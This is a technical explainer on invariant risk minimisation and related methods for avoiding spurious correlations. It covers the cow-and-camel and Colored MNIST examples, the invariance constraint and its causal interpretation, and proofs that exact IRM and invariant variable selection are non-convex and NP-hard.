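# Invariant risk minimisation and its gradient-norm penalty: how they target spurious correlations and what the relaxation costs

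## What problem was invariant risk minimisation meant to solve?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources so that the models keep working when conditions change. Models often fail after such a change because they have learned a regularity that held in the training data only because of how people collected them. IRM tries to use only the features of the input whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method along with a practical version, IRMv1, which adds a gradient penalty to the ordinary training loss.

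Their example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can do well in training by recognising the background. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Even if some training photographs show the reverse pairing, they often do not correct this reliance on background. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, explains in *Against All Likelihood* that the network applies the background rule to the majority and memorises the labels of the exceptions. Training error falls to zero, but the network still classifies every new photograph by its background.

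The example of the cow on the beach comes from real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed pictures of cows to a commercial image tagger. For cows on alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. This evidence is anecdotal, but the researchers also measured how a classifier performed in new locations. They trained it on images from ten fixed wildlife cameras, then tested it at those locations and at nine others in the same region, with the same species. Its error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at the new locations, so visible scenery cannot fully explain the increase.

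Much larger models trained on far broader data had related trouble in mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports tests of 15 visual question-answering models on 1,364 questions covering 124 types of misleading correlation. The best model answered 37.1% correctly. The benchmark overstates how often such models fail in ordinary use, because its makers started from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong.

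### Environments, risk and unstable features

Datasets often combine data from several sources, and the standard practice of shuffling them together discards information that IRM uses. For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST, a widely used set of small greyscale images, came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that training and test data would look alike. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling destroys the evidence of what changed from writer to writer and what stayed the same.

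An *environment* is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country, hospital, camera or year, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture, and 90% in another. A green background predicts "cow" well in both countries, but the strength of the correlation differs. Background is therefore an *unstable feature*, meaning that it predicts the label with a strength or sign that varies across environments, and its correlation with the label is *spurious*. The animal's shape is a *stable feature* if its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

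The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)],

where ℓ is a loss function such as squared error. Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the data and minimises the average loss over them. Arjovsky and colleagues set a different goal. They distinguish the training environments from a much larger set that also contains environments nobody has observed, and they want a small *worst-case out-of-distribution (OOD) risk*:

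Rᴼᴼᴰ(f) = max Rᵉ(f), where e ranges over the larger set.

This criterion is demanding, and what it requires of a model depends on which environments the larger set includes. If the link between background and label were the same in all of those environments, relying on the background would not be a mistake.

### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues make the difficulty exact with a three-variable example:

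- X₁ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ².
- Y equals X₁ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1.

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂ with a linear rule. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The larger set of environments allows any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂, and any noise variance for Y within a finite range.

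The best rule that uses both inputs predicts Y as X₁ plus an estimate of Y's noise, which is the only part of Y that remains uncertain once X₁ is known. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals Y's noise plus the noise in X₂, so the best estimate of Y's noise is σ²/(σ² + 1) times that difference. Adding X₁ gives a coefficient of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. The table compares this rule with the two regressions on a single input; the errors follow from the same equations.

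| Regression of Y on | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 on X₁, 0.91 on X₂ | 0.05 on X₁, 0.95 on X₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone keeps its coefficient when σ² changes. It is also the causal rule, since X₁ is what generates Y. And it has by far the largest training error, more than ten times that of either rival. Anyone who judged the three regressions by their fit to the training data would reject the stable one at once. (Stability by itself is not enough either. Predicting 0 for every input is equally stable and has no value.)

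The reason to predict from X₁ alone is that X₂ may behave differently in other environments. If one of them fixes X₂ at one million, any rule with a noticeable weight on X₂ makes absurd predictions, while Ŷ = X₁ is unaffected. Because X₂ can be arbitrarily large in the larger set of environments, Ŷ = X₁ is the only linear rule with finite worst-case risk.

### Why the existing methods miss the stable rule

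Pooling the two training environments in equal parts has the same effect here as training on a single environment with σ² = 15, because every variance and covariance in the example is linear in σ². ERM therefore puts a weight of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. More data from these environments would only make the estimates of these weights more precise. In a new environment with σ² = 0.1, the pooled rule has a mean squared error of 0.88, against 0.1 for X₁ alone. Without an intervention on X₂, the pooled rule has the lower error wherever σ² exceeds about 0.88. ERM fails in this example because the possible environments include some where σ² is small and some where X₂ no longer depends on Y.

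A natural response is robust learning, which minimises the largest risk across the training environments instead of the average, sometimes after subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk so that a noisy one does not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, this amounts to reweighted ERM. Minimising the largest risk is equivalent to minimising an upper bound on all the risks. At the solution, the gradients of the risks, multiplied by suitable non-negative weights, sum to zero. The solution is therefore a stationary point of the weighted sum of risks, and ERM is the special case with equal weights.

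No choice of weights helps in the regression example, because any mixture of the two environments behaves like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, which keeps the coefficient on X₂ between 0.91 and 0.95. Without baselines, the noisier environment is the worst case and the coefficient rises to 0.95, slightly further from the stable rule than pooling. Subtracting the variance of Y as a baseline makes the quieter environment the worst case, and the coefficient drops to 0.91.

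The equivalence is looser for neural networks than this example suggests. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows that worst-group training matches some reweighting when the loss is convex, as in linear regression, but need not when the loss is non-convex. It gives a case where no weighted average would select the worst-group solution. This does not contradict the result of Arjovsky and colleagues, which guarantees only a stationary point of the weighted average, because a stationary point of a non-convex function need not be a minimum. Worst-case training can thus differ from reweighting in a deep network, but it still optimises over the training environments alone and does not test whether a feature's relation to the label is stable.

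Another approach comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from one data source to another. Many of its methods learn a representation (a transformation of the input into features) whose distribution is the same in every environment. In the regression example, this requirement rules out the cause, X₁, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also rules out every useful linear combination of the inputs. A feature aX₁ + bX₂ has variance σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which changes with σ² unless a and b are both zero, and then the feature contains no information.

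Matching feature distributions also goes wrong when the mix of labels changes. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source environment where half the labels are positive and a target where nine in ten are. A classifier on matched features must predict "positive" equally often in both. If it predicts the source labels correctly, it says "positive" half the time in the target too, and can be right there in at most 60% of cases. (They state a ceiling of 20%, which their own proportions do not support.) *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a general form of the argument, a lower bound on the sum of source and target error:

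source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²,

where d_labels and d_features are distances between the two environments' distributions of labels and of features. If the label proportions differ and training drives both d_features and the source error towards zero, the target has to absorb the error that remains. The bound can be loose, as the same paper concedes, but the conflict it identifies is real. These methods hold the distribution of the features fixed. What the cow and camel problem needs is a fixed relation between the features and the label.

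### Invariant causal prediction, the forerunner

The idea of looking for a fixed relation predates IRM. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. The method is based on the observation that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes does not change when someone intervenes on the other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself.

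1. Take a subset of the input variables and test whether one linear regression of Y on that subset fits every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals.
2. Repeat the test for every possible subset, including the empty one.
3. Keep only the variables that appear in all the subsets the test did not reject.

The last step makes the method cautious. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the final set contains only true causes with probability at least 95%. With a single environment, there is no variation to exploit, so the method correctly returns no causes. The guarantee holds even when we don't know what changed between environments, which is a considerable advantage in practice.

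This method faced two obstacles on the cow and camel problem. The smaller one is its assumption that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment. The regression example violates this assumption because the residuals from the correct rule Ŷ = X₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Given enough data, the test therefore rejects the true cause along with the other three subsets, leaving no candidate. Peters and colleagues discuss ways to relax the assumption, so it does not necessarily rule the method out.

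Images are the larger obstacle. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture has 784 pixels and therefore 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets, a number with 237 digits. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or screening the variables beforehand. Either step greatly reduces the computation, but pixels are still unsuitable variables. Each variable in the gene-activity data that they analysed measures something that could plausibly be a cause, whereas a single pixel may show hide in one photograph and grass in the next. No fixed subset of pixels represents the shape of a cow. For images, the stable feature has to be some function of many pixels, which a method must construct rather than select from a list. Arjovsky and colleagues set out to learn such a function from data, replacing the search over subsets with a condition on the classifier built on top of the function.

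### Colored MNIST and its two-bit model

To test methods on images, Arjovsky and colleagues turned MNIST into a small version of the cow and camel problem, with colour in the role of the background. They called it Colored MNIST and built each example in four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
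3. Choose a colour code by copying the final label, then flipping the copy with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The label noise in the second step makes the task hard because it limits any classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy in every environment. A classifier that uses only colour reaches 90% and 80% in the two training environments, but 10% at test. Colour predicts the label better than shape does throughout training, so a classifier trained well by ERM will rely on it. Only the gap between 90% and 80% suggests during training that colour is unreliable.

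Colored MNIST is easier than many real problems because the mix of digits and the proportion of labels are the same in all three environments. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of domain adaptation that matches feature distributions within each label could in principle solve it equally well. Success on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that invariant risk minimisation would work on data where those proportions also shift.

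*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task further, to two binary inputs that permit exact calculation. In this *two-bit model*, the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input X₁ stands for shape and disagrees with Y with probability α, while X₂ stands for colour and disagrees with Y with probability β. The two disagreements are independent given Y, so the pair (α, β) fully describes an environment. In the families of environments that matter here, α stays fixed while β varies. Colored MNIST corresponds to training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) and a test environment (0.25, 0.9).

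ERM's predictions in this model can be calculated directly. Under squared loss, the best prediction for each combination of shape and colour is the average value of Y in the pooled data, where colour disagrees with the label 15% of the time. That average is 0.89 when shape and colour both point to +1, and −0.31 when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. The sign of the prediction follows colour in all four cases, so it is wrong 90% of the time at test. Kamath and colleagues, who define the loss as half the squared error, give this predictor a test loss of 0.985, almost twice the 0.5 that comes from always predicting 0. A predictor based on shape alone would output 0.5 or −0.5 and have a loss of 0.375 in every environment, including the test one. ERM does not choose it because the predictor that follows colour has a lower average training loss, about 0.22.

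## What does the invariance principle require?

Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into two parts. A *representation* Φ turns each input into features, and a *classifier* w turns those features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w(Φ(x)), or w∘Φ for short. (They use the word "classifier" even when the task is regression.) Exact IRM chooses both parts together:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

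subject to: for every training environment e, w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄.

The first line minimises the total risk over the training environments, as ordinary training does, but only among the allowed pairs of Φ and w. The second line determines which pairs are allowed. In each training environment, no other classifier using the same features from Φ may have a lower risk than w, and w must be the same in all of them.

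ERM only requires a classifier to be best on average across environments, so it can choose one that isn't best in any of them, like the pooled rule in the regression example. Exact IRM rules out such compromises. If the best way to use a feature differs between environments, the representation has to change until the same classifier is best in all of them.

### A condition on the expected label

For the most common losses, the constraint is equivalent to a simpler statement about the data. Because w can be any function, it can set its output separately for each feature value h. Under squared loss, the best output at h is the average label of the inputs that Φ maps to h. One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments only if those averages agree at every h that occurs in both. Conversely, if they do agree, setting w(h) to the shared average gives a classifier that is optimal in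 both. The constraint thus becomes

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every pair of training environments e and e′ and every h that occurs in both. Arjovsky and colleagues state this equivalence, and Kamath and colleagues prove it for squared and logistic loss. With labels −1 and +1, the best output under logistic loss is log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), where m is the average label at h. Different values of m give different outputs, so equal outputs again mean equal averages.

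When there are only two possible labels, the average determines the whole distribution, so the condition means that once Φ(x) is known, knowing the environment does not help predict the label. In regression the condition is weaker, since only the averages have to match. In the regression example, the average of Y given X₁ is the same in both environments although the noise variance changes, so exact IRM can keep X₁, which invariant causal prediction could not.

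*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) connects the condition to calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind that score predict illness differently in the two hospitals, so the classifier may depend on a spurious correlation. Wald and colleagues prove that a binary classifier calibrated in every training environment satisfies the invariance condition. Conversely, if a classifier's outputs satisfy the condition, one fixed adjustment to those outputs calibrates it in every training environment without raising its squared error in any.

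The constraint applies only to values of h that occur in both environments, so a representation can satisfy it by having no values in common between them. If each hospital's scanner prints the hospital's name in the corner of every image, no full image occurs in two hospitals. There are then no averages to compare, and the representation that keeps the whole image satisfies the constraint. The classifier can apply a different rule to each hospital, and the constraint does not determine what it will do in a new one.

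### Which predictors qualify in the two-bit model

The two-bit model has only four possible inputs, so we can check every representation. Only the way Φ groups these inputs matters. The table shows the expected label in each group for the training environments of Colored MNIST, where colour disagrees with the label 10% and 20% of the time.

| What Φ keeps | Expected label, β = 0.1 | Expected label, β = 0.2 | Same in both? |
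|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Shape | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | Yes |
| Whether shape and colour agree | 0 in both groups | 0 in both groups | Yes |
| Colour | ±0.8 | ±0.6 | No |
| Shape and colour | ±0.93 if they agree, ±0.50 if not | ±0.85 if they agree, ±0.14 if not | No |

Every other grouping puts at least one of the four inputs in a group by itself. The last row shows that the expected label for any single input depends on β, so those groupings fail too.

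Three representations remain, but they give only two predictors. Knowing whether shape and colour agree does not help predict the label, so the best prediction from that feature is 0, the same as from no feature at all. Kamath and colleagues point out that this representation uses colour, although the resulting predictor does not. Minimising the risk then selects the shape predictor, which has the lower loss. The constraint raises the training loss by roughly 0.15 compared with ERM, but the resulting predictor still works when the correlation between colour and label reverses.

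### How this differs from matching distributions

Domain adaptation methods that match the distribution of Φ(X) impose a different condition, which leads to the wrong feature in the two-bit model. Half of the images are red in every environment, whatever the value of β, so the distribution of colour never changes, and neither does the distribution of shape. Colour gives a lower training loss, 0.255 against 0.375 for shape. A method that matched feature distributions and then minimised risk would therefore choose colour and fail at test, as ERM does.

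Matching the distribution of Φ(X) within each label would keep shape and drop colour here, but only because the mix of digits is the same in both environments. Suppose instead that the digits 5 to 9 make up half of the images in one environment and 80% in the other, with 25% label noise in both. An image of one of these digits has label 1 with probability 0.75 in either environment, so shape satisfies the IRM condition. Among the images labelled 1, however, the share showing these digits is 75% in the first environment and 92% in the second, so matching within labels would reject shape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that when only the distribution of a discrete input changes, this kind of matching almost always rejects every useful representation.

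IRM has trouble with the opposite case, where the proportion of positive labels rises from 50% to 80% but the appearance of images within each label stays the same. Matching within labels now keeps shape, but exact IRM rejects it because the probability of a positive label given a positive shape rises from 0.75 to 0.92. Which condition is appropriate depends on whether the distribution of labels given features or of features given labels stays the same across environments, and that depends partly on what causes what.

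### The causal reading

Arjovsky and colleagues describe the environments with a *structural equation model*. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and an independent noise term, as in the regression example, where Y equals X₁ plus noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations, and each intervention produces a new environment. An intervention is *valid* if it meets three conditions:

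- The causal relations still contain no cycles.
- The average of Y given its direct causes does not change.
- The variance of Y given its direct causes stays within a finite range.

The larger set of environments then contains the result of every valid intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues claim that three properties of a predictor are equivalent over this set: it is invariant, it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and it predicts the average of Y from the direct causes of Y alone. They write that "one can show" this but give no proof. The intuition is that a valid intervention may change the effects of Y in any way, but may not change how the average of Y depends on its causes.

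Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove the link to worst-case risk under squared loss. They assume a representation Φ* for which the mean and variance of Y given Φ*(X) are the same in every environment. They also assume that in at least one environment, Φ*(X) contains all the information that X has about Y. In that environment, no predictor can do better than the mean of Y given Φ*(X). Since this predictor has the same risk in every environment, no other predictor can have a lower worst-case risk. The second assumption matters because, if the unstable features were informative in every possible environment, a predictor that made limited use of them might have a lower worst-case risk than one that ignored them.

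The claim about direct causes also depends on which environments are possible. Wald and colleagues give the example of predicting lung cancer from health records. Smoking causes the disease. The disease causes infections visible on a chest X-ray and, indirectly, the marks that technicians add to the image. The marks vary from hospital to hospital, but the way the disease appears on an X-ray does not. An invariant predictor can therefore use the infections as well as smoking, even though the infections are not a cause. This does not contradict Arjovsky and colleagues, whose larger set of environments includes interventions on every effect. If nobody expects hospitals to differ in how cancer looks on an X-ray, the realistic set is smaller and more features are stable.

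Colored MNIST illustrates the same point. Kamath and colleagues write the two-bit model with shape as an effect of the label, but in their experiments they choose the image first and then flip its label at random. Both procedures produce the same distribution of data, so invariance cannot show which way the causation runs. This is a problem for stronger causal claims. For example, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) argues that with diverse enough environments, any solution of exact IRM recovers the causal features. The argument treats any feature with an invariant relation to the label as causal, and the X-ray example calls that step into question.

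Invariance can be valued without tying it to causal graphs. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which holds across experimental conditions even though it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which. Lopez-Paz extends this into a general view of truth, on which we should judge a statement by whether it holds across relevant changes of circumstance rather than by its probability under one distribution. If a language model's training text repeated that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would assign the sentence a high probability. We would still reject it because encyclopaedias, teachers and newspapers disagree. The example makes a good case for comparing sources, but it works because the sources are independent and at least some are right. Lopez-Paz accepts that nothing settles in advance which changes of circumstance count, and exact IRM has the same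 gap because it takes the list of environments as given.

### Does an image cause its label?

The causal reading is awkward for image classification, the task that motivated IRM. If the image causes the label, the probability of the label given the image should be stable across environments, and ordinary training may be enough. If the label causes the image, that probability can change between environments.

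Bernhard Schölkopf considers digit recognition *anti-causal*, meaning that the task is to predict a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention to write a particular digit produces the pixels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which Schölkopf co-authored, describes some indirect evidence for this view. If images caused labels, extra images without labels would in general contain no information about how labels depend on images. In practice, such images often improve classifiers. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) similarly argues that a real cow causes the pixels in its photograph, not the reverse.

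Arjovsky and colleagues defend the opposite view in a dialogue between two fictional students at the end of their paper. The labels in most datasets are annotations that people produce by looking at the pixels. If annotators are consistent and work in the same way everywhere, the image nearly determines the label, and this relation does not vary across environments. One of the students concludes that this explains why ERM does so well at supervised learning. The dialogue allows for other cases, such as an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy of the same patient. That label is not a judgement about the image, and its relation to the image may well shift.

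Lu and colleagues find neither answer accurate and propose that hidden factors cause both the image and the label. They object to the annotation view because trained classifiers are often unstable across domains and easy to fool. This objection is weak, because a network can learn a poor approximation of a relation that is itself stable. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which label people mean. An annotation and the animal in front of the camera are different variables with different causes, although they usually have the same value.

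Ahuja and colleagues show that under *covariate shift*, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the full input does not, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as data accumulate, and neither clearly needs less data. When some inputs are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM can remain biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the stable predictor in the models they analyse.

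In the cow and camel problem, this means that exact IRM does not require removing the background if the animal is clearly visible in every photograph. The whole image then determines the label in every environment, so a representation that keeps everything satisfies the constraint and allows zero risk. With unlimited and varied data, ERM would also learn to recognise a cow on a beach. The failures that people observe in this case come from having few photographs like this and from how networks learn from them. The constraint excludes the background only if the image leaves some doubt about the label, for example because the animal is small or blurred, and the background helps to resolve that doubt by an amount that varies between environments. In Colored MNIST, the label noise creates this doubt artificially.

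### When two invariant predictors compete

Even a perfect solution of exact IRM can be the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and a label Y that is −1 or 1. A number θ between −1/6 and 1/3 identifies the environment:

- X₁ takes each of its three values with probability 1/3 in every environment.
- X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and −1 or 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each.
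- The expected label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone, and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone, in every environment.

They add a correction to the expected label given X₁ and X₂ together, to satisfy the last condition while preventing a predictor from using both inputs. The correction changes with θ but averages to zero given either input alone. They then check all 511 non-empty sets of inputs by computer and find that no invariant predictor can depend on both X₁ and X₂. Exact IRM must select either 0.3X₁ or 0.3X₂, since each has the lowest loss among the invariant predictors that use its input.

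With loss defined as half the squared error, the loss of 0.3X₁ is always 0.47, while the loss of 0.3X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ. X₂ helps only when it is nonzero, which happens less often as θ grows.

| θ | Loss of 0.3X₁ | Loss of 0.3X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| −0.05 | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| 0.20 | 0.470 | 0.488 |
| approaching 1/3 | 0.470 | approaching 0.500 |

If θ is negative in all the training environments, exact IRM chooses 0.3X₂. In the worst case, that predictor is no better than always predicting 0, which has a loss of 0.5. The other invariant predictor would have been slightly better than predicting 0 in every environment. Adding more training environments with negative θ would not help, because both predictors are invariant and 0.3X₂ would have the lower loss in each of those environments.

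The example works because a feature can have a stable relation to the label without giving a stable loss. The loss also depends on how often the feature takes informative values, which the constraint does not limit. Kamath and colleagues consider a stricter condition, that the joint distribution of the label and the representation must be the same in every environment. This would make the loss the same in every environment and select 0.3X₁. But no representation can meet the stricter condition if the proportion of labels varies between environments, and in other cases the condition would allow only a constant predictor even though exact IRM finds a useful one. They conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what we know about the full set of environments.

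## Why is the exact problem hard to solve?

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) gives a further proof that exact IRM can minimise worst-case OOD risk, but it also reports that researchers have proposed several ways to solve the problem and rarely discussed how well they work. There are three reasons to doubt that they work well: each constraint contains its own optimisation problem, the set of allowed predictors is not convex, and a closely related problem is provably intractable in the worst case.

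### A minimisation inside every constraint

Exact IRM is a *bi-level* problem. The outer search is for Φ and w, and each constraint depends on an inner search for the best classifier in one environment. To test a candidate Φ, an algorithm must find the best classifiers on Φ in every environment and check whether the environments share one. Changing Φ changes the features, so the inner searches must be repeated. In linear regression, each inner search only requires solving a system of linear equations. If w is a neural network, each inner search is a full training run, which may stop short of the minimum and leave it unclear whether the constraint holds.

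The constraint also gives no credit for coming close. In the regression example, take the single feature X₁ + cX₂ and let the classifier multiply it by a number. The best multiplier is

(1 + 2c) / (1 + 2c + 2c² + c²/σ²).

At c = 0 the best multiplier is 1 in both environments. At c = 0.1 it is 0.9828 in one and 0.9832 in the other, which violates the constraint. The only other value that satisfies the constraint is c = −½, where the feature is uncorrelated with Y and the best multiplier is 0. An algorithm that adjusts c in small steps, such as gradient descent, therefore violates the constraint as soon as it moves away from either value.

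If the risk is convex in w, we can replace each inner minimisation with the equation ∇Rᵉ(w∘Φ) = 0, where the gradient is taken with respect to w, because a convex function reaches its minimum exactly where its gradient is zero. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) does this, then solves the new problem by alternating between groups of variables. For a nonlinear classifier, a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum. Even for a linear classifier, the equations are hard to satisfy together. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes the whole problem as highly non-convex.

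### Ellipsoids that meet in separate pieces

The non-convexity is easiest to see when both parts of the predictor are linear. Φ is then a matrix, w is a vector, and the whole predictor is the vector v = Φᵀw. For convex risks, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that v is invariant, in the sense that some such Φ and w satisfy the constraints, if and only if

v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every training environment e.

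If w is optimal on Φ, then Φ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0, and multiplying by w gives the condition. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can use v·x as the only feature and multiply it by a classifier equal to 1. The derivative of the risk with respect to the classifier is then zero at 1, and because the risk is convex, 1 is optimal.

With squared loss, the condition becomes vᵀΣᵉv = vᵀuᵉ, where Σᵉ contains the average products of the inputs with each other and uᵉ contains their average products with Y. The solutions for each environment form an ellipsoid that passes through the zero predictor and that environment's least-squares solution. The invariant predictors are the points where the ellipsoids of all the environments intersect.

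In the regression example, a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ must satisfy

a² + 2ab + (2 + 1/σ²)b² = a + 2b

for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.05b² = 0, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The two ellipses touch at two points: the predictor that always outputs 0, and Ŷ = X₁. No point on the line between them qualifies. The predictor ½X₁, for instance, fails because doubling it would lower the risk in both environments. The zero predictor has a total risk of 60 and Ŷ = X₁ has a total risk of 30, but an algorithm that reaches the zero predictor cannot move to the better one without violating the constraints on the way.

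With more inputs than environments, the ellipsoids usually meet in curved surfaces instead of single points. Arjovsky and colleagues show an example in which the intersection has several separate pieces, one of them containing the zero predictor, and warn that the result of training therefore depends on its starting point. Kamath and colleagues note that for more general classes of classifier, even describing the set of invariant predictors is difficult.

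### Choosing invariant variables is NP-hard

Some non-convex problems have fast algorithms, so non-convexity alone does not prove that a problem is hard. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for the task of choosing variables. The setting has two environments and d input variables, and the algorithm knows all the covariances exactly, so there is no sampling error. For any subset S of the inputs, each environment has a best linear predictor of Y from S. The task is to decide whether some subset has the same best coefficients in both environments, with at least one of them nonzero.

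They prove that this question is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no such algorithm exists. Checking a single subset is easy, but there are 2ᵈ subsets.

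The proof translates a known NP-hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about subsets. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of k clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all be true. The translation has four steps:

1. Seven of the eight ways to settle a clause's three terms make the clause true. Create an input for each of these options, and one extra input, so that d = 7k + 1.
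2. In the first environment, make the inputs uncorrelated with variance 1, and give each a covariance of 1 with Y. The best coefficients are then all 1 for every subset.
3. In the second environment, give every input a variance of 5d. Give two options a covariance of 1 if they conflict, either because they belong to the same clause or because they set a variable in opposite ways, and 0 otherwise. Give the extra input a covariance of ½ with every option.
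4. Also in the second environment, set the covariance with Y to 5d + ½ for each option and to 5d + k/2 for the extra input.

A subset is now invariant only if its coefficients are also all 1 in the second environment. For each input in the subset, the variance plus the covariances with the other members must then equal the covariance with Y. For an option, this total must be 5d + ½. Conflicts add whole numbers, so the ½ can only come from the extra input. The subset must therefore include the extra input and have no conflicts. For the extra input, the total must be 5d + k/2, so the subset must contain exactly k options. Since none of these conflict, there is one per clause and they are all consistent with each other, so together they describe an assignment that satisfies the formula.

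The formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c)", for example, produces 15 inputs, which have 32,768 subsets. Exactly six of these subsets are invariant with nonzero coefficients, one for each assignment that satisfies the formula. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether such a subset exists could therefore quickly solve 3SAT.

### Why a unique solution or a rough answer does not help

Unrelated subsets of variables can be invariant at the same time, and this ambiguity might seem to be what makes the problem hard. In an example from Gu and colleagues, Y has variance 1 and X₂ is an effect of Y. X₂ equals ½Y plus noise of variance 1 in one environment, and 2Y plus the same noise in the other. The best coefficient on X₂ for predicting Y is 0.4 in both environments, so X₂ passes the invariance test, as does the cause of Y.

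The problem remains hard even when it has at most one solution. 3SAT remains hard when a formula has at most one satisfying assignment, in the slightly weaker sense that a fast algorithm for this case would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm that is correct with high probability. The translation turns each satisfying assignment into exactly one invariant subset, so these formulas become problems with at most one solution.

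Accepting an approximate answer does not help either, although it does in the search for a sparse model, one that uses few variables. Finding the best sparse linear model is also NP-hard in general, but a convex substitute that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients predicts well even when it picks some wrong variables. Its prediction error shrinks at a rate of at least 1/√n with n examples, and at a rate of 1/n under a further mild condition. Approximation fails in the search for invariant variables because including an unstable feature creates a bias that more data cannot remove, rather than the small random error that a superfluous variable adds to a sparse model.

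Gu and colleagues show that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a modest approximation. In the translated problems, every correct coefficient is 0 or 1. If a fast algorithm always found a predictor whose squared distance from an invariant one was less than 1/(20d) of the labels' total mean square, each coefficient would be within ½ of its correct value. Rounding would then recover the subset and solve 3SAT. A refined construction raises this threshold to the order of 1/dᵋ for any fixed ε > 0, which falls very slowly as d grows when ε is small. Gu and colleagues leave open whether the threshold can be a constant.

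Several natural restrictions fail to make the problem easier:

- requiring the residuals to have the same distribution as well, as invariant causal prediction does;
- assuming that every non-invariant subset gives clearly different predictions in the two environments;
- assuming that each input is correlated with only a few others.

### What the theorem leaves open for IRM

The theorem is about keeping or dropping whole input variables. It is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out fast algorithms for the data people collect. For instance, the same paper proposes a weighted penalty on the coefficients that works efficiently under additional assumptions.

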